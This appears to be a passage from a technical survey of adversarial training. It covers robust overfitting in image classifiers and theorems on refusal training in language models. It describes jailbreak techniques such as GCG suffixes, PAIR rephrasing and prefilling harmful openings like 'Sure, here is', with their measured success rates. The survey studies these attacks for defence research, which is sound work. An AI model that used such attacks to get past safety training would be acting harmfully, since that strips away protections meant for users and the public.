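These curves changed how researchers read earlier results. TRADES, a method that adds a term to the loss to balance ordinary accuracy against robustness, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, which many took as a substantial advance. Rice and colleagues found that this result depended on using a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from soon after the learning rate was cut. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error was 50.6%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best checkpoint, reached 42.3% with the same architecture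 and attack. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match almost all the recent improvements.

Choosing a checkpoint by its test error makes the test unfair, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used performance on those to decide when to stop training. On a smaller network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

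The result was surprising partly because of a pattern called double descent. As networks grow, test error first falls, then rises around the size at which they can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Many researchers saw this as the reason large networks can safely memorize their training data, and longer training seemed to be another way of making a model more complex. In adversarial training, however, larger networks had lower robust error, while longer training eventually raised it. Doubling the network's width lowered the best robust error from 43.2% to 41.8% and the final robust error from 51.4% to 48.8%, but the wider network's error still rose 7 points between its best checkpoint and its last.

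### Catastrophic overfitting

Running a ten-step attack on every image makes training slow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is faster because it takes a single step, moving each pixel value in the direction that raises the loss. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) used it in *Fast is better than free* to train CIFAR-10 networks in about 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for training with a seven-step attack on the same fast schedule.

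When the step started from the unaltered image, the network classified 85% of ordinary test images correctly and 0% of those attacked with 50-step PGD. Starting from a random point within the threat set raised robust accuracy to 44%, and a slightly longer step raised it to 46%. Training with the seven-step attack gave 51%. In the failed runs, a reasonably robust network lost all its robustness to PGD within a couple of epochs but kept improving against FGSM. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting.

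Wong and colleagues suspect that the training attacks were too uniform. A full step from the original image either changes a pixel value by exactly the maximum, up or down, or leaves it unchanged. The network may learn to withstand only those changes, and PGD did tend to break the collapsed networks with changes of intermediate size. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) disputes part of this. It shows that a random start doesn't reliably prevent the collapse, and argues that it helps mainly by making the changes smaller. One of Wong and colleagues' runs fits either explanation. With a random start and a step of 16, every pixel value ended up at the limit again, so the changes were both uniform and large, and robust accuracy returned to 0%.

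The two kinds of overfitting require different tests. Robust overfitting appears on new images under the same attack used in training. Catastrophic overfitting is a sudden, extreme case of overfitting to the attack, and it appears even on the training images under a stronger attack. Wong and colleagues detect it by running five-step PGD on a single batch of training images after each epoch. That check can't reveal robust overfitting because it uses no new images. Robust overfitting can also occur without catastrophic overfitting. In an FGSM run that Rice and colleagues had adjusted to prevent catastrophic overfitting, robust test error still rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

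For language models, overfitting to the attack may well be the bigger danger, because a model could learn to resist the prompts that one weak search tends to find but remain vulnerable to many others.

### Proposed explanations for robust overfitting

The most common explanation is that the training set is too small for robust learning, as the sample-complexity theorem of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. A lack of network capacity is a less likely cause. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes networks whose output can change no faster than their input. After 3,000 epochs, one had almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even for changes with a Euclidean length of 1, but its accuracy on test images was far lower. The network was large enough to fit these 50,000 images robustly, though a much bigger dataset might need a bigger network.

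Others have blamed robust overfitting on wrong or ambiguous labels. These can't be the whole cause, because *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) demonstrates it in linear classifiers trained on clean data. Penalizing large weights or stopping early avoids it. The law of Bubeck and Sellke requires label noise, so it would not cover a refusal dataset on which all annotators agree, but training on that dataset could still produce robust overfitting.

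Another explanation concerns the inner maximum. A small change in the weights can make a different perturbation the worst one, and the gradient of the robust loss then jumps. *PRBench* (2025) summarizes an analysis by Xiao and colleagues, who allow for such jumps with a constant $\eta$:

$$\|\nabla_\theta f(\theta_1,z)-\nabla_\theta f(\theta_2,z)\|\le \beta\,\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+\eta.$$

Here $f(\theta,z)$ is the robust loss on example $z$, and $\beta$ limits how fast its gradient can change apart from the jumps. The paper's bound on the generalization gap contains an extra term proportional to $\eta$. Because this is an upper bound, it is consistent with robust overfitting but doesn't prove that it must occur. With text, the gradient can jump in the same way whenever an update changes which prefix is most damaging.

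The choice of objective may also affect robust overfitting. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) replaces the usual min-max problem with one in which the attacker and the defender optimize different scores. With this method, BETA-AT, the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10 performed about equally well. The refusal training of Lyu and colleagues also has the attacker and the defender optimize different scores, so it might avoid robust overfitting for reasons unrelated to text.

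In *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) prove that a network can fit its training data robustly and still do well on new data if the data is of good quality, the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large. They show that infinitely many such networks exist, but this doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find one.

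### What worked

On CIFAR-10, early stopping recovered the full 8 points of robust accuracy that the Wide ResNet lost after its best checkpoint. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that ordinary accuracy often continues to improve after robust accuracy has peaked, so stopping early can sacrifice some ordinary accuracy. In the main CIFAR-10 run, this loss was only half a point.

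Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting on the smaller network, including cutout, which blanks out part of each image, and mixup, which blends pairs of images. The final robust error was 48.8% with cutout and 49.1% with mixup, both worse than the 46.9% from early stopping. Only adding 500,000 extra images labelled by another network to early stopping clearly improved on early stopping alone, lowering the best error to 40.2%.

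Weight averaging keeps a running average $\theta'$ of the weights and uses it in place of the latest weights $\theta$. After each update,

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\theta' + (1-\tau)\theta,$$

with $\tau$ slightly below 1. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, found that this raises robust accuracy but doesn't stop the later decline, because the average gradually forgets the older, better weights. It helps most when something else already prevents the decline. Together with CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, it reached 60.07% robust accuracy, compared with a previous best of 57.14% without extra data. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) offers a reason: checkpoints from the same run can have equal overall accuracy and still make mistakes on different images, so combining them cancels some of the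 mistakes.

Generated images helped more. Rebuffi and colleagues got 63.58% with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and 64.20% when they added CutMix. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) then varied the number of generated images while keeping every run at 400 epochs of 50,000 images each. They measured accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

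| Generated images | Robust accuracy at best checkpoint | At last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 100,000 | 58.85% | 53.42% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

This is the best evidence that a shortage of varied data drives robust overfitting in images. All these runs used weight averaging, so the first row also confirms that averaging alone does not eliminate the problem. The generator was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain required no new photographs. It did depend on the quality of the generated images, since a million from a hasty version of the generator gave 57.78%, against 63.35% for a million good ones.

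With plenty of data, long training became useful again. In runs with 20 million generated images, increasing training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised final robust accuracy from 63.84% to 67.30%.

The runs also suggest roughly how much repetition does harm. Without generated images, accuracy peaked at epoch 91. With 50,000 generated images, it peaked at epoch 171, and each epoch used 35,000 of them, so the network had seen each one about 120 times. With 100,000, it had seen each one about 96 times by the peak. In all three cases, accuracy began to decline after roughly 90 to 120 views per image. This may be partly a coincidence, because the learning rate was changing at the same time. But if repetition is the cause, refusal training that makes only a few passes over its data may stop long before robust overfitting could begin. Large language models may memorize in far fewer passes than these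 image networks, though, in which case overfitting could begin sooner.

### Current scores and their limits

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, pushed this approach much further. Their best network trained on 300 million different generated images and reached 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 93.68% on ordinary images. As of April 2026 it still ranked first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers. An add-on called MeanSparse raised the network's robust accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports consistent gains from another use of diffusion models, which is to train classifiers to match their internal representations.

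To see what further scaling could achieve, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million images. Nearly all runs showed each image only once, which rules out overfitting through repetition. They fitted the test loss with

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of images and $E$ the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other constants come from the fit, and $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. With good images, the best use of extra computing power is to increase $N$ and $D$ at about the same rate. Earlier record holders had been too large for their data. For the same amount of computation, a network with 79 million parameters beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million, by about one point.

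The fit also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used. Part of the limit comes from the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 examined the 2,629 attacked images that the best network had misclassified, and the original label no longer seemed to fit 727 of them. The attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. Leaving those images out raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

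Attacks on prompts can have the same problem. A rewritten request may no longer ask for anything harmful, and refusal loss would then penalize a harmless answer. Prefilling mostly avoids this.

### A matching experiment on refusals

To test for robust overfitting in refusals, researchers would have to plot robust loss after every epoch, separately for training requests and requests the model has never seen. The unseen set would have to exclude paraphrases of training requests, or memorization could be mistaken for generalization.

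The attack has to stay the same from epoch to epoch. For a search such as GCG, this means rerunning the same procedure with the same budget against every checkpoint, since suffixes found against an early checkpoint may no longer work on a later one. With prefilling, the threat set can be a fixed list of, say, 100 openings. Researchers can then try them all at every checkpoint and compute the maximum exactly, so a rise in that maximum on new requests can't be due to a more successful search.

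A third curve, for a stronger attack on the training requests, would separate the two kinds of overfitting. That attack should also stay the same throughout. The main patterns would be:

| Training requests, training attack | New requests, training attack | Training requests, stronger attack | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss falls | Neither kind of overfitting |
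| Loss falls | Loss falls, then rises | Loss falls | Robust overfitting |
| Loss falls | Loss falls | Loss rises | Overfitting to the attack |

Training should continue well after the loss on the training requests has flattened, and through at least one cut in the learning rate. A run of three epochs with no sign of overfitting would show only that three epochs are safe. The plot should also include the attack success rate, because average loss can rise when a few refusals become much less likely, even if hardly any more attacks succeed.

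Because a model that refuses everything would have very low loss, the training data should include harmless requests, some close to harmful ones, and the plot should track over-refusal. Robust overfitting is most likely to show up in requests near the border between harmless and harmful, where refusing every request is wrong.

Two comparisons would help identify the cause. The first would train on the same requests without an attack, to check whether plain refusal training shows the same rise. The second would follow the design of Wang and colleagues, varying the number of distinct requests while keeping the number of updates constant. If the rise shrinks with more distinct requests, the explanation from images probably applies to text too.

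The test set also has to be large enough. At a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 2.8 percentage points on HEx-PHI's 330 instructions and 0.5 on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If each checkpoint were tested on a separate sample of 330 requests, an 8-point rise would be only about twice the standard error of the difference. Using the same requests at every checkpoint should reduce this noise, and repeating the run with several random seeds would show whether the turning point is stable.

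## Theorems about language models: where refusal training acts and how far it extends

An image classifier outputs one label per input, but a language model generates its reply token by token, and refusal training may change its predictions for some tokens but not others. Theorists have studied where in a reply the training takes effect and whether protection against short attacks extends to longer ones.

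### Why late positions learn little

Refusal training usually scores every token of an example refusal, so in principle it could change the model's behaviour at every position. Lyu and colleagues prove that it mainly changes behaviour at the first few positions, under an assumption they call autoregressive consistency. The assumption is that past some position $t_c$ in a reply, whether a refusal or a harmful answer, the base model (the model before refusal training) gives the reply's actual next token a probability above $1-u$, where $u$ is small. The position $t_c$ must also come well before the end of the reply, since the assumption would be trivially true if $t_c$ were beyond the last token.

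The argument starts from the last step of the model's computation. The model calculates a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of the probabilities with respect to the scores is the matrix $A=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. When one token has nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores hardly affect the probabilities, so $A$ is small. Its eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1, which gives

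$$\|A\|_F^2\;\le\;1-\sum_i p_i^2\;\le\;1-(1-u)^2\;<\;2u,$$

where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

By the chain rule, the derivative of the probabilities with respect to the weights $\theta$ is $A$ times the derivative of the scores. If the derivative of the scores has norm at most $C$, then

$$\|\nabla_\theta\, p\| < C\sqrt{2u}.$$

A late position therefore contributes little to the training gradient, at most $C\sqrt{2u}/(1-u)$ for the usual loss $-\log p$. Late predictions also respond weakly to any update, whichever position caused it. This second effect matters for attacks because it also applies late in harmful answers, where the model still behaves much as it did before refusal training.

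To extend this from one update to many, Lyu and colleagues follow how $u$ grows. Each update makes late tokens slightly less certain, which loosens the bound for the next one. If $S$ bounds the total distance that the weights travel during training, late predictions change by at most

$$2aS\sqrt{u}+a^2S^2,$$

where the constant $a$ depends on $C$ and on the curvature of the probabilities. The theorem requires a learning rate low enough to keep this sum below a chosen tolerance. It covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. But it covers only training that moves the weights a short way. Over longer distances the second term dominates, and that term does not depend on how certain the model was.

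When the assumption does hold, the effect is stronger than the stated bound of $\sqrt{2u}$ implies. The eigenvalues of $A$ are never negative, so the sum of their squares is at most the square of their sum, and $\|A\|_F$ is below $2u$. For $u=0.01$, the bound is 0.02 instead of 0.14.

### Measured probabilities

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For the base models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They note that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings would be acceptable, and present the result as support for a "soft" version of the assumption.

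The proof does not carry over to the soft version. With $u=0.5$ the bound becomes $\|A\|_F<1$, which is true of every softmax.

The training signal is not small at these probabilities either. For a target token $y$, the gradient of $-\log p_y$ with respect to the scores is $p-e_y$, where $e_y$ has a 1 in entry $y$ and zeros elsewhere. Its length is at least $1-p_y$ and at most about 1.41. If $p_y$ averages 0.5 over late positions, the length averages at least 0.5, more than a third of the maximum. A refusal can be hundreds of tokens long, so the late positions could together contribute more training signal than the early ones.

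A different assumption could rescue the conclusion. Suppose that, once a refusal has begun, the example refusals continue as the base model itself would continue them. The target $y$ then occurs with probability $p_y$, and the average gradient is

$$\sum_y p_y\,(p-e_y)=p-p=0.$$

Training on the late tokens of a refusal has no average effect on the weights, because the model already continues refusals the way the training examples do. Individual examples still produce gradients, but these average to zero, however uncertain each token is.

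Qi and colleagues found evidence that points in this direction. They made base models, which had no refusal training, start their replies to harmful instructions with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. Continuing safely is a weaker condition than matching the wording of the training data, so the cancellation is probably only partial.

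### Openings that training seldom visits

Qi and colleagues explain the weakness differently. They argue that the model learns little about what should follow harmful openings because, as the first section described, such openings are nearly absent from training.

The two explanations fit into one formula. Take the earlier example of a model that starts harmfully with probability $q=0.001$ and then continues harmfully with probability $h=0.8$, so that its total chance of harm is $H=qh$. Let $a$ and $b$ now be the scores behind the two choices, so that $q=1/(1+e^{-a})$ and $h=1/(1+e^{-b})$. Training that minimizes $H$ pushes on them with strengths

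$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial a}=q(1-q)\,h\approx 0.0008,\qquad \frac{\partial H}{\partial b}=q\cdot h(1-h)=0.00016.$$

Qi and colleagues describe the effect of the factor $q$ in the second expression, and Lyu and colleagues describe that of $h(1-h)$. Here $q$ weakens the push on $b$ far more, dividing it by 1,000, while $h(1-h)$ is 0.16 and can never exceed 0.25. The push also weakens as training succeeds and $q$ falls. When $q$ reaches one in a million, the push on $b$ is another thousand times weaker.

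If training always supplies the harmful opening, $q$ drops out of the formula. A recovery example, which puts a refusal after that opening, also removes the saturation, because its loss $-\log(1-h)$ has derivative $h$ with respect to $b$. This derivative is 0.8 here and approaches its maximum of 1 as harmful continuation becomes certain. The gradient theorem therefore gives no reason to think late positions resist training. Lyu and colleagues draw the same conclusion and train their model on recovery examples.

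Finished models show the pattern that both explanations predict. Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models along 330 harmful answers using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than later. As they prefilled more of each harmful answer, attack success rose from near zero to over 50%. Lyu and colleagues inserted short harmful spans at random points in refusals, and in more than 75% of cases Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it did not go back to refusing. They counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, so some of those continuations may have been harmless.

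Qi and colleagues also measured gradients directly, although in training that removed refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. The gradients were much larger at the first few tokens than later, as one would expect if the aligned model already assigned high probability to the later tokens of a harmful answer. After six updates, the share of harmful replies had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%.

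*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a rival account, in which early tokens get stronger gradients because of their position in the sequence. Later tokens depend on longer contexts, which dilutes their signal. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. Neither mechanism depends on how predictable the text is.

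*ShallowDefend* (2026) provides evidence on this disagreement from models that write an assessment of the request, then a decision, and then the response. The divergence between the trained and untrained models is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. If position alone mattered, the peak should have stayed at the first tokens. The finding fits better with the idea that training acts where the outcome is still undecided. If so, an adversary who prefills a favourable assessment and decision could presumably make the model behave as if it had never had the training.

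### Short training attacks and long test attacks

Generating long adversarial prompts for training takes a lot of compute. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that training on adversarial suffixes of length proportional to $\sqrt M$ is enough for a model to withstand suffixes of length $M$.

The theorem concerns a much simpler system than a chatbot. The prompt is a list of $N$ worked examples $(x_i,y_i)$ followed by a query $x_q$. Each $x_i$ is a random vector with $d$ coordinates, and $y_i=w^\top x_i$ for a hidden vector $w$ that changes from prompt to prompt. The model is a single attention layer without the softmax. It has to predict $w^\top x_q$ from the examples alone, without changing its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. The adversary appends $M$ further examples and moves each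 of their $x$ vectors by up to $\varepsilon$, leaving the $y$ values unchanged.

Fu and colleagues replace the exact min-max loss with an upper bound that they can minimize in closed form. The solution is easiest to read when the coordinates are independent with variance 1. The trained model then predicts

$$\hat y = c\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_i x_i\right)^{\!\top}\! x_q,\qquad c=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{d+1}{N+M_{\text{train}}}+\varepsilon^2 d\,\dfrac{M_{\text{train}}^2}{(N+M_{\text{train}})^2}},$$

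where $n$ is the number of examples in the prompt. With many unaltered examples the bracket is close to $w$, so the prediction is close to $c$ times the correct answer. Adversarial training does nothing here except reduce $c$, which makes the model respond less to its whole prompt.

This is also the source of the square root. The squared error that an attack can cause grows like $M_{\text{test}}^2$. Once the last term dominates, $c$ shrinks like $1/M_{\text{train}}^2$, and the squared error shrinks like $1/M_{\text{train}}^4$. For $\varepsilon$ of order $\sqrt d$ and suffixes no longer than the order of $N$, the robust error is at most of order

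$$d+\frac{d^2}{N}+N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^{4}.$$

Suppose training uses suffixes of 20 tokens and the attack uses 120. The ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ is then $\sqrt{120}/20\approx0.55$, compared with 0.22 when the attack also uses 20 tokens. The last term of the bound is 36 times as large for the longer attack, so the theorem does not guarantee that the model withstands 120-token attacks as well as 20-token ones. Bringing that term back to its 20-token value would require training on suffixes of $20\sqrt6\approx49$ tokens, which is still well short of 120.

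Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters against GCG, the suffix optimizer described earlier. For each model and test attack, they combined six training lengths from 5 to 50 tokens with eight test lengths from 5 to 120. The test set had 100 harmful requests. In all their experiments, training at 20 tokens cut the success rate of attacks of up to 120 tokens by at least 30%. Training at 20 tokens took 12 to 14 hours per model, compared with 18 to 20 hours at 50 tokens.

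GCG's attack success rate correlated strongly with the ratio $\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}/M_{\text{train}}$ for all five models, with coefficients above 0.7. The results varied for four attacks not used in training. The table gives the correlations for two of the models, with an asterisk marking those that were not statistically significant.

| Test attack | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0.76 | 0.87 |
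| BEAST | 0.26* | 0.58 |
| AmpleGCG | −0.07* | −0.24* |
| Zhu's AutoDAN | −0.12* | 0.16* |
| GCQ | 0.00* | 0.72 |

For Llama-2-7B, the correlation was not significant against Zhu's AutoDAN either. Fu and colleagues note that AmpleGCG and Zhu's AutoDAN almost never succeeded after training, which left little variation to correlate. For BEAST and GCQ, they suggest that training against one attack may not carry over well to others.

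Even the strong correlations provide little evidence for the square root. Attack success should rise with test length and fall with training length under almost any theory, so a ratio without the square root might correlate just as well. A proper test would compare several formulas on the same data. The 48 points are also not independent, because they come from only six trained versions of each model, so the correlations look more significant than they are.

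The length of the suffixes used in adversarial training matters less when the adversary rewrites the whole request. PAIR, an attack in which another language model rephrases the prompt, succeeded against the original Vicuna-7B on 84% of requests. Its success rate fell to 53% after training with 5-token suffixes, 42% with 20-token suffixes, and 55% with 50-token suffixes. Adversarial training helped a good deal, but longer suffixes brought no steady improvement.

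### Perturbed embeddings and real tokens

Continuous adversarial training perturbs embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens, which an attacker who types text cannot do. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) try to explain why the training still helps against token attacks.

They add an embedding matrix $W$ to the regression model, so that it works with $Wx_i$ instead of $x_i$. During training, the adversary moves each embedded example by up to $\varepsilon$. During testing, he moves the last $M$ of the original inputs by up to $\rho$. Up to constants, the robust error after training is at most

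$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+O(1),$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$, the factors by which it stretches vectors in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. For a given $W$, a larger training radius $\varepsilon$ lowers the bound on attacks against the original inputs.

Simple geometry connects the two kinds of attack. Moving an input by $\rho$ moves its embedding by at most $\sigma_{\max}\rho$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. If that is less than the training radius $\varepsilon$, training has already covered the change. In a chatbot, however, the attacker replaces one token with another, and the new token's vector may lie well outside that radius. The continuous model then gives no direct guarantee, although the training may still help.

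The bound also improves when the singular values are closer together. With two singular values and $\varepsilon=1$, the fraction $\sum\sigma_i^4/(\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4)$ equals 1 if both values are 1, but about 4.8 if they are 1.5 and 0.5, which have the same mean. Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty to the training loss, a coefficient $\beta$ times the sum of squared deviations of the singular values from their mean. They call the method embedding-regularized continuous adversarial training (ER-CAT) and compare it with ordinary continuous adversarial training (CAT) on six models.

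The table shows GCG's average success rate over five tries per prompt. The win rate, which measures helpfulness, is how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of an older reference model, adjusted for length.

| Model | GCG success, CAT | GCG success, ER-CAT | Win rate before training | Win rate, CAT | Win rate, ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 12.6% | 16.4% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
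| Mistral-7B | 7.4% | 7.6% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 23.6% | 15.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 16.8% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 18.0% | 16.0% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

ER-CAT made Vicuna and Mistral much more helpful than CAT did, but slightly less robust against GCG. Llama-2 became more robust and lost little helpfulness. The method did badly on Llama-3.1, where win rate fell by 16 points, robustness against GCG improved by one point, and the success rate of the BEAST attack rose from 4.4% to 9.0%.

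The gains are hard to attribute to the singular values. The two methods also weighted the adversarial part of the loss differently, at 0.5 for CAT and 0.1 for ER-CAT, and a lower weight could by itself preserve helpfulness. Varying $\beta$ between 0.2 and 1.0 had no consistent effect. Fu and Wang suspect that their optimizer cancels much of the change in $\beta$, and they found that the penalty may not have narrowed the spread of singular values by much. The comparison lacks a run with the lower weight and no penalty.

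### What linear regression can show about refusals

Fu and colleagues defend the analogy on the grounds that both problems involve a sequence with an adversarial ending and use min-max training. They add that a token can also be written as a vector, with a 1 in its own vocabulary position and zeros everywhere else, so replacing a blank token with an adversarial one moves that vector by a distance of $\sqrt2$.

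Unlike a chatbot, the regression model produces a single number and does not take its own output as input. Safe entry and recovery are therefore the same for it, and it cannot show how learning concentrates at early tokens. The results apply more naturally to adversaries who write the prompt than to those who prefill the reply. The simple attention layer also averages over all examples, which limits the influence of any one, whereas in a chatbot a few words such as "Sure, here is" can change the whole answer.

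The bounds also do not rule out a trained model that does worse than one that has learned nothing. A model that ignores its prompt and always predicts zero has a robust error of $\tfrac12\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The bound of Fu and colleagues is never below $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$, and that of Fu and Wang is never below $\mathrm{Tr}(\Lambda)$.

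The closed-form solutions move towards that useless model as training gets harder. With $N=100$, $d=10$ and $\varepsilon^2=10$, training on suffixes of 20 examples gives $c\approx0.26$, so the model's answers on ordinary prompts are about 26% of the correct size. Training on suffixes of 50 gives $c\approx0.08$, which reduces them to about 8%. In the embedding version, if all singular values equal $s$ and there are many examples, the corresponding factor is about $1/(1+d\varepsilon^2/s^2)$, so a larger $\varepsilon$ again makes the model less responsive. A model that learns its own embeddings could offset this by increasing $s$, since only the ratio $\varepsilon/s$ matters.

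Always predicting zero resembles always refusing. The regression theorems thus suggest that training on short attacks can protect against long ones by making the model attend less to everything in its context. If chatbots learn in the same way, longer training suffixes should increase over-refusal or make answers less helpful. The fall in win rates after continuous adversarial training fits this, and so does Fu and Wang's finding that Vicuna's helpfulness dropped quickly as they increased the radius in CAT. However, a chatbot could do better by learning to ignore the suffix and still respond to the request. The simple attention layer cannot do this because it treats every example alike. Experiments that report only attack success don't show which of these a chatbot has learned.

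### Can a long enough prompt always win?

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, making a bad behaviour rare cannot protect a model, because some prompt will still bring it out almost fully.

They score every sentence from $-1$ for very bad to $+1$ for very good, and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a bad and a good component:

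$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+,\qquad \alpha>0.$$

The bad component must keep an expected score of at most some $\gamma<0$ after every prompt. It must also be distinguishable from the good component, meaning that for sentences drawn from $P_-$, the logarithm of the ratio of each new sentence's probability under $P_-$ to its probability under $P_+$ must average more than $\beta$.

The adversary writes a prompt $s$ that looks as if it came from $P_-$. By Bayes' rule, the log odds of the bad component after reading it are

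$$\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}+\log\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

The second term grows by more than $\beta$ per sentence on average, so it eventually outweighs the first, however small $\alpha$ is. A prompt of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\log\frac1\alpha+\log\frac1\tau+\log4\right)$$

sentences is enough to bring the expected score below $\gamma+\tau$.

For Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that $\log(1/\alpha)$ lies between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ between 5 and 20. With $\tau=0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of about one to seven sentences. Making the bad component a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by only 0.3 to 1.4 sentences. Picking the best of $n$ replies adds $(\log n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt. Limiting prompt length could protect a model in theory, but a limit of seven sentences would make most chatbots useless.

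They tested the mechanism on Llama 2 13B Chat, using a copy fine-tuned to show the bad behaviour as a proxy for $P_-$. Prompts sampled from the copy changed the chat model's behaviour after about three sentences, close to what the fitted values predicted, and a protective instruction at the start delayed the change by about one sentence. The main test concerned a lack of agreeableness in statements about oneself and the other concerned opposition to immigration, so neither involved refusing harmful requests.

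Later work has mostly supported the premise that training makes harmful behaviour rarer without removing it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues this from research on reasoning, where reinforcement learning seems to change how often models use abilities they already have. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, observe that lowering an output's probability leaves it possible. They put filters around a range of current models and found that more filtering lowered the rate of harmful outputs, but the rate levelled off above zero. They identified harm by keywords, so some of the remaining outputs they counted as harmful could be harmless.

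The theorem requires more than a non-zero probability of harm. If a model writes a harmful sentence with probability 0.001 each time, regardless of what came before, no prompt makes harm more likely. The theorem does not apply to this model because it has no bad component that persists. The chance of $n$ harmful sentences in a row is $0.001^n$, which falls below any fixed $\alpha$ as $n$ grows.

The same reasoning applies to a model that can recover. Suppose after any harmful text it has at least a 10% chance per sentence of turning to a refusal and staying with it. The probability that it remains harmful for 50 sentences is at most $0.9^{50}$, about 0.5%, and keeps falling with length, so no component with a fixed weight can stay harmful forever. Such a model would still be dangerous because it could give a lot of help before it stopped, but the theorem doesn't rule out training that raises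 the 10% to 99%.

The result is therefore a strong argument against relying only on training the model to start safely. If training makes harmful openings rare but doesn't change how the model continues them, it reduces $\alpha$ and may leave the bad component intact. Training on recovery examples undermines the assumption that this component persists, but the assumption fails completely only if the model recovers after harmful text of any length, including text much longer than the openings used in training.

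## Provable guarantees for text: what certificates cover

A certificate would cover a whole threat set at once, whereas no test can try every prefix. Researchers certify large image networks with randomized smoothing, and several groups have adapted the method to prompts, though some of the adaptations give much weaker guarantees than the original.

### Randomized smoothing for images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier out of an existing one, $f$. To label an image $x$, they add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value, run $f$ on the result, repeat this many times and return the most common label. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that label under noise and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image whose Euclidean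 distance from $x$ is less than

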